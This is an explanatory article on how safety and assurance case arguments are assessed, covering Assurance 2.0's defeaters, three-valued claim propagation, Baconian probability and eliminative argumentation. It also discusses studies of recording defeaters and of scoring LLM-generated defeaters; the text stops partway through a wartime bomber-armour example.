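# How the arguments in safety and assurance cases are assessed

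## What an assurance case is and what there is to assess

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has some critical property. If the property is safety, the case is usually called a safety case. Developers write assurance cases for systems such as aircraft flight controls, nuclear power plants and, more recently, advanced AI systems. A certification authority or other reviewer reads the case before deciding whether to accept the system. A case always concerns a particular use of the system in a particular setting.

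*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) dates the idea of a safety case with an explicit argument to the 1970s. Engineers then had to explain how a system's design and the checks made on it together showed that it was safe, where before they might have handed over only the results. In the 1990s the argument took a standard form, a tree of statements with evidence at the bottom.

### Why testing is not enough

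Running a system to see whether it fails is not a practical alternative to an assurance case when failures must be very rare, because the system would have to run for far too long. The rules for commercial aircraft require catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that none is expected in the whole operational life of all aircraft of a type. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024), Robin Bloomfield, of City St George's, University of London, and John Rushby, of the research institute SRI International, put that life at 100 million to a billion flights of about 90 minutes each. From this they derive a failure rate no worse than about 10⁻⁹ per hour, or one failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a one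 in ten chance of at least one such failure from just one of the many critical systems on board.

Suppose a team runs the system for *n* hours, sees no failure and knows nothing else about it. If every failure rate seemed equally plausible beforehand, then

$$P(\text{no failure in the next } m \text{ hours}) = \frac{n}{n+m}.$$

When *m* equals *n*, this is one half. A billion hours without failure therefore gives only even odds of getting through another billion. A billion hours is about 115,000 years, so a thousand copies running in parallel would still need more than a century to accumulate that many.

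Repairing faults as they turn up does not make the approach work. In failure data from a command and control system, Littlewood and Strigini found that the total test time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure after 40 failures, and 70 times after 130 failures. Faults that cause frequent failures are repaired early, and those that remain rarely cause any. Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), where they accepted that fast computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. Such tests raise other doubts, such as whether the test equipment and the method of judging outputs correct can be trusted.

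Yet authorities do certify aircraft, and the safety record is good. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that in practice nobody tests a system without other information about it. If engineers are already 95% confident, from the way they designed and analysed the software, that it contains no critical faults, then *n* hours without failure make a further 10*n* likely. Initial assurance also needs to cover only the first few months and the first few aircraft, rather than the full life of the fleet. Operating experience then supports the next extension, so 10,000 hours of testing might be adequate. This reasoning depends on the 95% confidence, which has to be justified in the assurance case.

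### The parts of a case

A claim is a statement about the system or its surroundings that is either true or false. The top claim is the one the whole case supports. An argument step is an inference to a parent claim, either from the subclaims offered to support it or directly from evidence.

In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) redraw a toy case first published by Zhao and colleagues. A hazard here is a condition that could lead to harm.

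- Top claim: System S is safe.
- Subclaim: Hazard A is identified and eliminated.
- Subclaim: Hazard B is identified and eliminated.
- Sideclaim: The list of hazards is complete.

Evidence sits below the claims it is meant to support. For hazard A, the evidence might be a fault tree, which is a diagram of how component failures could combine to produce the hazard. For hazard B, it might be the report of a test campaign. Evidence records what people observed or analysed, and a person has to judge whether it establishes the claim above it.

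The sideclaim states the conditions under which the argument step is justified. Logically it is one more premise, and the whole step reads

$$(\text{list complete} \wedge \text{A eliminated} \wedge \text{B eliminated}) \supset \text{S is safe},$$

where ∧ means "and" and ⊃ means "implies". Bloomfield and Rushby nonetheless set it apart from the subclaims, because conditions of this sort are often the main source of the doubt that remains, and they want assessors to look at them directly. This one demands more than it seems to. S might cope with A alone and with B alone and still fail when both strike together, so a complete list has to cover combinations as well. The developers could support the sideclaim with evidence that they carried out a well-accepted method of hazard analysis diligently, or they could leave it as an explicit assumption.

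Two notations are common for drawing such arguments. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s, shows claims as "goals" in rectangles, argument steps as "strategies" in parallelograms, and references to evidence as "solutions" in circles. Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE), which the safety consultancy Adelard developed, uses those three words for its elements. Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* describes the argument element as optional where the reasoning is obvious.

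The choice of notation matters little for assessment, except that Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) has a symbol for statements left intentionally unsubstantiated. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) calls these assumptions and draws them as ovals marked "A". In one of its examples, which argues over hazards, "All credible hazards have been identified" is an assumption. When the completeness of a hazard list appears this way, the author has so far offered no support for it. The standard also states that drawing an argument in GSN does not make the argument true.

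### What an assessor can ask

A reviewer of the case for System S might object that nobody considered hazard C, say a fire in the battery compartment, or might produce a test log in which the safeguard against hazard B failed to operate. A recorded objection is a defeater, and it can target a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence. The test log is also counterevidence, because it is evidence against a claim in the case. The developers may show that the objection is mistaken, or change the system or the argument to address it. If they leave it unresolved and knowingly accept it because its risk is negligible or manageable, it is a residual concern.

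An argument is valid if its conclusion follows whenever its premises are true. Without the sideclaim, the argument about S is invalid, because the battery could burn even if A and B were both gone. With the sideclaim, the argument is valid even if the engineers overlooked C, because validity concerns only what would follow if the premises were true. An argument is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. If the engineers did overlook C, the argument about S is valid but unsound.

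No assessor can be certain that every premise is true. Bloomfield and Rushby's method, Assurance 2.0, therefore requires a judgement that is indefeasible, meaning so well justified that no credible new information would change it.

That leaves the strength of belief. Confidence is the assessor's subjective probability that a claim is true, and doubt is one minus confidence:

$$\text{conf}(X) = P(X), \qquad \text{doubt}(X) = 1 - \text{conf}(X).$$

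Soundness does not come in degrees, so assessors can also ask how confident they are in a sound argument's conclusion. An assessor who is 95% confident that a hazard is gone, for example, has 5% doubt about it. Bloomfield and Rushby imagine a sound case whose developers relax the threshold for evidence and replace a demanding kind of software test with a less demanding one. The case can remain sound, but everyone would surely believe its top claim a little less. Knowing how much confidence differs is useful because many industries grade the rigour of assurance by risk and would like to know what the extra money buys. It also helps people make decisions based on safety cases for AI, which generally make yes-or-no claims. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) gives the example "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". An executive who must act on that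 claim will want to know how far to trust it.

### Uncertainty in the world and uncertainty about it

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the world. For example, how many sensors will fail during a mission is partly a matter of chance, however well the engineers understand the sensors. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limits in our knowledge of the world, such as not knowing whether the fault tree for hazard A left out a way for the hazard to arise. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, hold that much of the uncertainty about safety claims is epistemic, and conclude that expert judgement will remain important in assurance cases.

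Probabilities can enter a case in two places, and confusing them causes a lot of trouble. A probability can be part of a claim. Instead of "System S is safe", the top claim could be "System S fails dangerously less than once in 10,000 hours". The evidence and the lower claims are then about failure rates too, and reliability theory connects them. Bloomfield and Rushby call this internal probabilistic assessment. External assessment gives a probability *that the claim is true*, whether or not the claim contains a number. The two can occur together, as in "95% confidence that the failure rate is below *x*".

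The same failure-free testing gives less confidence in a stronger claim. Suppose S has run for 10,000 hours without failing, and every failure rate again seemed equally plausible at the start. Confidence that the true rate is below *x* per hour is then 1 − e^(−10,000*x*). This gives more than 99.99% confidence that S fails less than once in 1,000 hours, 63% for less than once in 10,000 hours, and under 10% for less than once in 100,000 hours. Littlewood and Strigini therefore pair a claim with the confidence in it, and hold that nobody ever knows a claim about a failure rate for certain. They report that some practitioners they respect strongly oppose using probabilities for design faults and consider it a temptation to self-delusion.

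Even a small doubt about the argument can swamp an impressive number inside it. Bloomfield and Rushby give a formula for the overall risk *R*:

$$R = P_{ok} \times R_{ok} + (1 - P_{ok}) \times R_{\neg ok}.$$

Here *P*ₒₖ is the probability that the assurance argument is correct, *R*ₒₖ is the risk if it is, and *R*¬ₒₖ is the risk without the argument to rely on. Suppose the claimed failure rate is 10⁻⁹ per hour, the assessor is 99% confident in the argument, and the rate without it might be 10⁻⁴ per hour. The overall rate is then about 10⁻⁶ per hour, a thousand times the claimed rate, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% chance that the argument is wrong.

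### Developers and assessors

Developers must build a safe system and give true and compelling reasons for believing it is safe. Assessors must make sure that the developers have done this, and must be confident in accepting or rejecting the result. Assessors review the case and do not rebuild it. However, Bloomfield and Rushby note that assessors may commission independent analyses, which can bring in new evidence and force a revision, and may write their own statement to justify the decision.

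An assessor therefore starts with an argument that someone else wrote in the system's favour. Its writers are susceptible to confirmation bias, the tendency to read information as support for what one already believes. Competent outside reviewers are a good defence, but Bloomfield and Rushby observe that such reviewers are typically involved only occasionally, and mostly towards the end. They therefore advise developers to look for defeaters themselves while they are still developing the case.

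### Two ways of reaching a judgement

In staged assessment, assessors first settle the objections, then check that the remaining positive argument is sound, and only then estimate how strong it is. Assurance 2.0 is the most developed method of this type. For System S, the test log shows that the safeguard against hazard B failed, so assessors could not move on to soundness or strength until somebody had explained the failure, corrected the fault or knowingly accepted the risk.

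Integrated assessment calculates a single result from support, objections and uncertainty. Some methods use belief functions, which let an assessor give weight to "don't know" as well as to "true" and "false". Others turn the argument into a Bayesian network, a model made of linked probabilities. The failed test could then stay in the case for System S and lower the final value.

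## Resolving objections and counterevidence first

Staged assessment begins with objections, such as the failed test of the safeguard against hazard B. Once the developers have resolved every objection, the case consists of reasons to believe the top claim, plus a list of risks that people have knowingly accepted.

Proponents of resolving objections first reason that an objection is either right or wrong. If it is right, S or its case has a flaw, and good evidence about hazard A does not repair it. If it is wrong, it should not count against S. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, therefore expect defeaters to be active only while people are developing or examining a case. They contrast this with logics of exceptions, where "birds fly" permanently carries the rider "unless they are penguins". In an assurance case, the developers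 have to change the claim, the argument or the system until the objection no longer applies. Defenders of integrated assessment dispute that this has to happen before anyone scores the argument.

### What an objection can attack

In *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (2012), Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein sort defeaters by what they attack. They credit the philosopher John Pollock with two types, rebutting and undercutting defeaters, and Henry Prakken with a third, undermining defeaters. Their example is the argument "Harry was born in Bermuda, so Harry is a British citizen." The last column applies the same types to System S.

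| Type | Target | Harry | System S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | Harry renounced his citizenship | The safeguard against hazard B does not work |
| Undercutting | The inference | Both his parents were foreigners who had not legally settled in Bermuda | Nobody considered a battery fire, so eliminating A and B might not make S safe |
| Undermining | The evidence | Harry was born in London | The test report is for an older version of the software |

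If Harry renounced his citizenship, he is not British. If his parents were foreigners, his place of birth no longer shows that he is British, but he might have acquired citizenship later. The third objection also leaves open whether he is British, since a man born in London may well be. So a true rebutting defeater means the claim is false, and the developers have to change the system or the claim. With the other two types, the claim could still be true, and a better argument or evidence might be enough.

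Somebody has to think of the objections before anyone can resolve them. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote template arguments for autonomous systems, suggest looking for untreated hazards, personal bias and thin test coverage, or building a counter-case that tries to refute the claim. They compare the search for defeaters to hazard analysis and leave systematic methods for it to separate work. This limits what the stage can show, because a case might have no open objections only because nobody examined it very hard.

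### From objection to outcome

In Assurance 2.0, anyone with a concern about part of an argument adds a defeater to the argument's diagram and points it at that part. The wording can be as vague as "I think there's something missing here". Somebody later investigates the concern and either dismisses it or sharpens it into a specific statement. They record the investigation in a subcase, a small argument attached to the defeater.

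If the subcase shows that the defeater's claim is true, Bloomfield and colleagues call the defeater sustained, and the developers must revise the case and perhaps the system. If it shows that the claim is false, the defeater is refuted and the original argument stands. The developers can also accept a defeater as a residual concern.

Settled defeaters can stay in the file as commentary. After a repair, the developers mark the defeater as addressed and explain what the problem was and how they solved it. An assessor who later has the same worry can find the answer there.

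### Three values and how they spread

While objections are open, it makes little sense to ask whether the whole case is true. Assurance 2.0 instead works out which parts of it people are still contesting. Every claim has one of three values: true, false or unsupported. "Unsupported" means that the question is open, either because the argument is unfinished or because a defeater is in the way. The values spread upwards from the bottom of the diagram:

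- An assumption is true. A claim with nothing beneath it is unsupported.
- A claim about what somebody measured, such as "the team ran the tests and logged the results", is true if the evidence is present.
- A claim about what the measurement means, such as "the safeguard works", is true if the evidence strongly favours it, unsupported if the evidence is weak, and false if the evidence strongly contradicts it.
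- In an ordinary argument step, the parent claim is true if the sideclaim and all the subclaims are true. Otherwise it is unsupported.
- If a defeater's claim is false, the rest of the case keeps the values it would have had without the defeater. If the defeater's claim is true or unsupported, the claim it affects becomes unsupported, whatever other support that claim has.

A defeater that points to an argument step or to evidence affects the claim directly above it. Rebutting, undercutting and undermining defeaters therefore all have the same effect on the values, but they need different repairs.

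An objection (a "defeater") that nobody has investigated blocks a claim just as a proven one does, so any reviewer can hold up a case by voicing a suspicion. This is less harsh on the developers than it may seem, because marking the claim "unsupported" only means that work remains. Somebody has to finish investigating the defeater if it is itself unsupported, or revise the case if it is true.

The failed test shows why "false" does not travel upwards through an argument step. The log strongly contradicts "the safeguard against hazard B works", so that claim is false. The claim above it, "Hazard B is identified and eliminated", rests on the safeguard, and it is tempting to call that false too. However, the argument only contains

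$$\text{safeguard works} \supset \text{B eliminated},$$

and from this it does not follow that

$$\neg\,\text{safeguard works} \supset \neg\,\text{B eliminated},$$

where ¬ means "not". S might have a second safeguard, or it might operate only in places where hazard B cannot arise. Drawing the second statement from the first is a fallacy known as denying the antecedent. The claim about hazard B is therefore unsupported, and so is the top claim. Nobody would approve S on that basis, but the log has not proved that S is unsafe.

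As a simplification, values move only upwards through the case. If somebody challenges the definition of "safe" at the top, the lower claims keep their values, even though everything below might be establishing the wrong thing. Bloomfield and colleagues concede that any rule for spreading doubt can be disputed, but consider theirs good enough to direct people to the parts that need work. Goal Structuring Notation has a similar way of drawing challenges but leaves experts to judge their consequences.

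### An objection to an objection

Suppose the developers of System S have supported every claim, and the top claim is true. A reviewer then adds defeater D1 against the sideclaim that the hazard list is complete: "A battery fire could cause harm that the list does not cover."

The developers think D1 is unfounded, so they attach a second defeater, D2, to it: "No battery fire could cause harm that the list does not cover." To support D2, they supply test results showing that the battery cells did not burn even when punctured, and purchasing records showing that S contains only cells of that model. The reviewer then adds D3: "The tests used new cells, and old cells might burn."

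| Situation | D2 | D1 | The hazard list is complete | System S is safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has objected | none | none | true | true |
| The reviewer raises D1 | none | unsupported | unsupported | unsupported |
| Investigators find that D1 is right | none | true | unsupported | unsupported |
| Instead, the developers establish D2 | true | false | true | true |
| The reviewer raises D3 against the tests | unsupported | unsupported | unsupported | unsupported |

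The claims about hazards A and B stay true throughout. If investigators find that D1 is right, the developers list the battery fire as hazard C, protect against it, and add the subclaim "Hazard C is identified and eliminated" to the argument. They can then mark D1 as addressed.

D1 is an exploratory defeater because it gives a reason to question the sideclaim rather than simply negating it. D2 is an exact defeater. An exact defeater points directly at a claim or another defeater, states the target's precise negation, and replaces any argument the target had. The target is false if the exact defeater is true, true if it is false, and unsupported if it is unsupported. People write claims in ordinary language, so the software cannot identify which defeaters are exact, and the user has to mark them.

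If D2 were an ordinary defeater, establishing it would only make D1 unsupported, and an unsupported D1 still blocks the sideclaim. Bloomfield and colleagues write in their introduction that a well-supported second defeater refutes the first. By their own rules, however, D2 refutes D1 only if D2 is exact or if the evidence for D1 turns out to contradict D1. D2 also needs its own support, because answering "not X" with "not not X" only restates X.

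One example is a newly installed electric light. The electrician argues that the light works because the bulb, the switch and the wiring are all in order. One defeater is that this is not enough, since any of the three might work now but soon fail. An exact defeater for the claim "the bulb soon wears out" is that the bulb is an LED and will last, which makes that claim false. But nobody has addressed the switch or the wiring, so the objection about future failure and the top claim that the light works both remain unsupported. The objection is therefore useful, and the electrician should extend the case to cover future failures.

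Software support was incomplete when the rules appeared. Bloomfield and colleagues noted in May 2024 that their tool did not yet handle reasoning with false claims, whereas Bloomfield and Rushby describe a plug-in that applies the method and shows which defeaters are still active.

### Objections that the developers accept

Some objections never go away. A system might tolerate the failure of one sensor, and experience might suggest that this is enough, but two could always fail together. Bloomfield and Rushby require the developers to consider, for each such concern, how likely they are to be wrong in accepting it and what the worst consequences would be. The combination must fall below a threshold. They sort the risks into four classes:

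- Significant: a single concern poses a risk above the threshold. The developers cannot accept it and must eliminate or mitigate it.
- Minor: a single concern is below the threshold, but many of them together might exceed it.
- Manageable: a group of minor concerns is small enough, in number and combined severity, to stay below the threshold.
- Negligible: many concerns of a similar kind stay below the threshold even when taken together.

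Static analysis tools check program code without running it. They try to prove statements such as "this division never divides by zero", and people have to review the ones the tools cannot decide. Each review carries a small risk of error, so the number of undecided statements matters. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that 10 might be acceptable, but not 100. If each had a 0.1% chance of hiding a serious fault, and the chances were independent, 10 would give about a 1% chance of at least one such fault and 100 would give nearly 10%. By contrast, warnings about programming style might be negligible however many there are.

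The only concerns that may remain at the end are negligible ones and a manageable group of minor ones. The rules then give each accepted concern, or defeater, the value false, as if somebody had refuted it. This keeps the final argument positive, but the top claim looks the same whether the developers accepted no concerns or fifty, so an assessor has to read the list of accepted concerns as well as the diagram. Sorting the concerns also requires rough estimates of likelihood, well before the stage meant for estimating the argument's strength.

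A finished case can also be reopened. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* points out that new threats and vulnerabilities may come to light after an AI system is in use. It recommends a quick way to investigate them and a systematic way to decide which defeaters to address first.

### Building a whole case from refuted objections

In eliminative argumentation, engineers list the reasons why a system might be unsafe and refute them one by one, instead of collecting support for the claim that it is safe. Goodenough and colleagues, who developed the method at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, trace the idea to Francis Bacon, who thought that confidence in a theory should grow as people rule out the ways it could be wrong. A branch of such an argument ends in a "terminator". *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance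 Cases* (2024) describes one called "Is OK", which marks an inference that is not open to objection because its premise and conclusion are equivalent.

The method appeals partly for psychological reasons. BlackBerry QNX's *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* describes how the company began asking its engineers to argue that a system was unsafe, so that confirmation bias would help them find problems. This is the company's own account, not a controlled comparison. Bloomfield and Rushby also cite a paper on the machine protection system of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN, which reports that the method has been used successfully on real systems.

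Logically, the method gains less than it might seem to. Refuting the listed reasons shows that S is safe only if there are no others:

$$\text{S is unsafe} \supset (\text{A remains} \vee \text{B remains}),$$

where ∨ means "or". This holds only if the hazard list is complete. Given a complete list, the statement is just another way of writing that S is safe if A and B are gone. An eliminative argument therefore needs the same sideclaim as a positive one, and an overlooked battery fire defeats both.

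In Assurance 2.0, engineers can argue eliminatively by attaching the exact defeater "System S is unsafe" to the top claim and trying to refute it. The reasons beneath the defeater are joined by "or", since any one of them is enough to make S unsafe. The published rules don't fully support this kind of argument, because the parent in an "or" step is true if the sideclaim and at least one reason are true, and unsupported otherwise. So even when the engineers have refuted every reason, "System S is unsafe" is unsupported rather than false, and the top claim stays open. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that "false" may legitimately pass from subclaims to their parent when the subclaims together are equivalent to it. Their tool does not do this, because it does not interpret what claims mean, and they advise users to restructure the argument with an exact defeater.

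### Counting resolved objections

Goodenough and colleagues also propose a measure of progress. If people have identified *n* defeaters and eliminated *i* of them, the claim's Baconian probability is *i*/*n*, read as "*i* out of *n*". The name and formula come from the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen. This is not a probability in the usual sense, because zero out of ten means that nobody has eliminated any of the defeaters yet, not that the claim is certainly false.

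Goodenough and colleagues give the example of a program with four blocks of code. They want to know whether any block contains an error so gross that the program fails every time it reaches the faulty statement. One successful test runs blocks 1, 2 and 4. There are four rebutting defeaters, each saying that a particular block contains such an error, and the test eliminates three. All three undermining defeaters remain: the method of judging success might be wrong, the results might belong to another version of the program, and the record of which blocks ran might be mistaken. The only undercutting defeater is that the inference from successful runs to error-free blocks might fail, and it is eliminated because the inference follows from the definition of such an error. Four of the eight defeaters are therefore eliminated, which is written 4/8. They insist on not reducing this to 1/2, which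 would mean two objections with one resolved.

They compare this with ordinary probability. If each of the four blocks has a one in a thousand chance of containing a gross error, the program is 99.6% likely to be free of gross errors before any testing and 99.9% likely after three blocks have been tested, so testing hardly seems to matter. The count of eliminated rebutting defeaters goes from 0/4 to 3/4 and shows that block 3 is still untested. The count is clearly more helpful for seeing what remains to be done.

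The score is a poor basis for deciding whether to accept a system, though. Suppose the developers of System S have resolved 9 of 10 objections. If the tenth has a one in five chance of being right and would make S unsafe, nobody should be more than 80% confident in the top claim. If its chance is one in 100,000, it hardly matters, but the score is still 9/10. The developers could also list 90 spelling mistakes in the documentation as defeaters, correct them all and reach 99/100. If a diligent assessor then found ten new hazards, the score would fall to 99/110, although S would be no less safe. A team under pressure to report a high score would have a reason to add trivial defeaters and to stop looking for serious problems.

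Goodenough and colleagues recognise much of this and write that the numbers should take account of how likely and how important each defeater is, but they leave the matter for later work. They also show that the score depends on the argument's arrangement. If the same program has two possible paths and the test covers one of them, the count of rebutting defeaters is 1/2 instead of 3/4, even though the test and the single gap are the same. They conclude that nobody should compare scores from different arguments.

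Assurance 2.0 cannot produce an inflated score of this type, because a single active defeater leaves the affected claim unsupported. This also means that a trivial objection blocks the case just as a serious one does, until someone refutes it, fixes the problem or accepts the risk.

The two methods also differ on what a resolved objection is worth. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, describe two views. The deductive view is that resolving an objection, or "defeater", only restores the confidence the argument had before. The view behind Baconian probability is that finding and resolving a defeater should add some confidence. Each seems right about some objections. Showing that a spelling mistake is harmless adds no information about System S. But if independent engineers spend a month trying to set its battery on fire and can't,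 that is a good reason to believe more firmly that the battery is safe.

### Recording objections and judging their quality

Whichever method a team uses, people who were not there need to understand what the objection was and why it was closed. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) reviewed 46 papers on assurance cases and related subjects, such as the documentation of AI models, to find out what a record of an objection should contain. Two of the researchers coded the material independently and then reconciled their differences. The review produced 16 criteria under five themes: where the defeater came from, whether outsiders can audit it, its justification and scope, the quality of the response, and the exchange of arguments about it.

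The resulting card has fields for what, when, who, why, where and how. In one example, the claim is that a small drone can fly safely in the current wind, and the objection is "unless unexpected wind shear or turbulence occurs at higher altitudes". The card would record who raised the objection and how, the severity and likelihood of the problem, the conditions in which it applies, the remedy and its limits, and any remaining risk. A count of resolved defeaters leaves out severity and likelihood. For D1, the battery objection, the card would also preserve the argument about old and new cells.

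Gohar and colleagues applied the cards to two systems and report that this exposed hidden assumptions and gaps in reasoning. They present the exercise as a feasibility demonstration and have not yet tested whether other engineers or auditors make better decisions with the cards.

Language models can now produce objections in bulk, so someone has to pick out the useful ones. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, studied 171 AI-generated defeaters that Viger and colleagues had produced in 2024 from two industrial cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and the other for the machine protection system of the Large Hadron Collider. Two safety experts had scored each defeater on what the flaw was, where it lay and why it mattered. A score of 0 meant absent or non-compliant, 1 meant generic, and 2 meant specific and reasonable.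 One defeater was that the collider case relied entirely on a single system for detecting beam loss. It scored 2 for what and where, but only 1 for why, because the fault assumed in its reasoning was described in broad terms.

The experts often disagreed. Rohlinger and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance:

| Aspect of the defeater | Cruise control | Collider |
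|---|---|---|
| What the flaw is | 0.383 | 0.167 |
| Where it lies | 0.442 | 0.329 |
| Why it matters | −0.024 | 0.147 |

When scoring why the cruise-control defeaters mattered, the two experts agreed on 42 of 75 (56%), slightly below the 57% expected by chance. This is partly because both gave most defeaters a 2, which makes chance agreement high and kappa hard to raise. Even so, they disagreed on the other 33.

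Rohlinger and colleagues then trained classifiers to assign the scores automatically from the wording of each defeater and its similarity to the part of the case it attacked. The classifiers reached an average F1 score of 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect match with the experts' labels. Rohlinger and colleagues report that the classifiers' labels matched those of individual experts more consistently than the experts' labels matched each other.

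This is a weaker test of quality than it seems, because the labels came from the same two people. One of them gave a 2 for "why" to 55 of the 75 cruise-control defeaters, so a program that always answered 2 would have matched that expert 73% of the time. The scores also measure how clearly a defeater states its objection, not whether the objection is true. Such a classifier could help a team set aside vague complaints about System S, but D1 is clear and specific, so somebody would still have to find out whether old battery cells burn.

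## Checking that the positive argument is logically sound

Suppose the developers of System S have resolved every objection and are left with a tree of claims in its favour. Assessors must then decide whether the top claim follows from what lies beneath it. This check is separate from judging how strongly to believe the claim. Rushby (2017) proposed the split because, in his view, a dozen published methods for calculating confidence treated a case as a collection of evidence and ignored its logic. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* counts the separate check as a key strength of Assurance 2.0, since other probabilistic methods either assume that the argument is sound or try to verify it while calculating confidence.

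Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, write that assessors can complete the first two stages, checking the logic and resolving the defeaters, in either order. They insist only that both are finished before anyone calculates a probability for the top claim.

### Reading the argument as a proof

Assurance 2.0 treats a finished argument as an informal proof. Every step must be deductive, meaning that the sideclaim and the subclaims together entail the parent claim, as they do in the hazard step for System S. In an inductive step, the subclaims make the parent claim likely but do not guarantee it, as when engineers inspect 50 units, find the wiring sound and conclude that it is sound in all the others. Bloomfield and Rushby observed in 2020 that the steps in real assurance cases were often inductive.

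The deductive reading is called natural language deductivism. The philosopher Trudy Govier introduced the term as a pejorative, to stress that people arguing informally don't reason this way. Bloomfield and Rushby agree that debaters use looser kinds of inference, but they think an assurance case should meet a higher standard than a debate, and they adopt the label "with pride".

The proof is informal because its premises are only "reasonable or plausible", so its conclusion is also only reasonable or plausible. It also contains very little difficult reasoning. If engineers prove mathematically that a program meets its specification, they use separate tools, and the case contains a claim such as "the code satisfies the specification", with the mathematical proof as evidence.

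### Building blocks and the check on the graph

A free-form argument can use any kind of step. Assurance 2.0 originally allowed only five kinds, called building blocks, and Bloomfield and Rushby have since added exact defeaters as a sixth.

| Block | What it does | Example for System S |
|---|---|---|
| Concretion | Supports a general claim with a more precise one | "S harms nobody in normal warehouse use" supports "S is safe" |
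| Decomposition | Splits a claim over a list | Hazard A is gone and hazard B is gone |
| Substitution | Moves from one property or description of the system to another | "The design stops hazard B" supports "the finished product stops hazard B" |
| Calculation | Works out a parent claim from several values | The failure rates of two sensors give the rate at which both fail |
| Evidence incorporation | Connects evidence to a claim about it | The test report supports "the team ran 500 tests" |
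| Exact defeater | Negates a claim | Refuting "S is unsafe" establishes "S is safe" |

Because there are so few shapes and each claim is treated as a single unit that is either true or false, checking validity only requires checking the diagram's structure. The diagram must be connected, have one top claim and contain no loops. Every branch must end in evidence, an assumption, a concern that the developers have accepted, or a separately assessed subcase. The claim that one step establishes must be exactly the claim that the next step uses. Clarissa, the software for Assurance 2.0, largely guarantees this by drawing the claim once and connecting both steps to it.

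Checking that an argument diagram is valid is easy to automate because the check ignores what the claims mean. It would therefore accept "The casing is blue, therefore S is safe" if a photograph of the casing were attached as evidence. The check treats each step as a premise, so a valid diagram shows only that the top claim follows if every step is good. A person still has to judge whether the argument is sound, including whether a blue casing implies safety.

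Each step therefore comes with a written justification for why the parent claim follows. Clarissa treats the justification as good unless someone attaches a defeater to the step. Bloomfield and Rushby chose this over tick boxes because it records the reason for a disagreement. But a step nobody has read looks the same as one that ten engineers have examined, so assessors need some other record of who reviewed what. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* describes Clarissa as helping to ensure validity and soundness. This is right about validity, but the software helps with soundness mostly by keeping track of human objections.

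Bloomfield and Rushby want most steps to rest on "theories", which are reusable explanations that specialists write and review separately, so that each case needs fewer fresh judgements. They illustrate this with a teaching example by Michael Holloway, in which a teenager, Jon, wants his father to let his friend Tim drive him to a game. The case for Tim as a safe driver has four parts: he meets the legal requirements, he has had no accidents, he has a reputation for careful driving, and nothing in his life is making him drive worse than usual. These are reasonable topics, but Jon's father cannot know whether they are sufficient. Bloomfield and Rushby would have experts on young men's driving settle that in a theory, which the case would cite. The father would still have to judge whether the theory is credible and whether it fits Tim. Citing theories saves a lot of work where good ones exist,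 as they do for some kinds of software testing, but much less where nobody understands the subject well.

### Finding and repairing a gap

Cassano and Maibaum, in *Dotting the Is and Crossing the Ts*, ask when a safety argument is properly formulated, and take as their example "All identified system hazards have been mitigated. Therefore, the system is safe." The word "identified" is where the trouble lies. One way to test such a step is to look for a situation in which everything offered in support is true and the parent claim is false. For System S, a battery fire provides one:

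| Situation | A and B eliminated | List complete | S is safe | Step without the sideclaim | Step with the sideclaim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B are the only hazards | true | true | true | holds | holds |
| The battery can also catch fire | true | false | false | fails | holds |

The longer step still holds in the second row because its sideclaim is false there. Adding the sideclaim makes the inference valid but does not change the battery itself.

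A team that divides its argument by component has to show both that it has covered every component and that the claim carries over from the parts to the whole. For example, a system could weigh 50 kg even if each of its components weighs less than 10 kg.

Developers can add a missing subclaim directly to a decomposition step, but some other blocks accept only one subclaim. Suppose tests on version 1 of the software support the claim "the safeguard works", but S now runs version 2. The missing claim is "version 2 leaves the safeguard unchanged". The developers could insert it beneath the existing argument, or they could narrow that argument's conclusion to "the safeguard works in version 1" and add a step above that combines this with the missing claim. Bloomfield and Rushby describe both repairs and note that the second leaves the original argument almost unchanged.

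Developers who suspect a gap in a step of the argument but cannot yet identify it can add a placeholder sideclaim, "something missing here". This sideclaim has no support, so the step stays open until someone identifies the gap.

### What the evidence is and what it means

An assessor cannot use logic to judge whether a test report is convincing, so Assurance 2.0 brings evidence into the argument through two claims. The measured claim describes what the evidence is, for example "the tests exercised every part of the code". The useful claim states what the evidence means for the case, such as "there is no unreachable code". A substitution step connects them, and its justification has to explain why the useful claim follows from the measured claim.

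Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate why it helps to keep the two apart with a story from the Second World War. The US Army Air Force asked a group of statisticians in New York where to add armour to its planes. It had counted the bullet holes in planes that came back damaged:

| Part of the plane | Holes per square foot |
|---|---|
| Engine | 1.11 |
| Fuselage | 1.73 |
| Fuel system | 1.55 |
| Rest of the plane | 1.8 |

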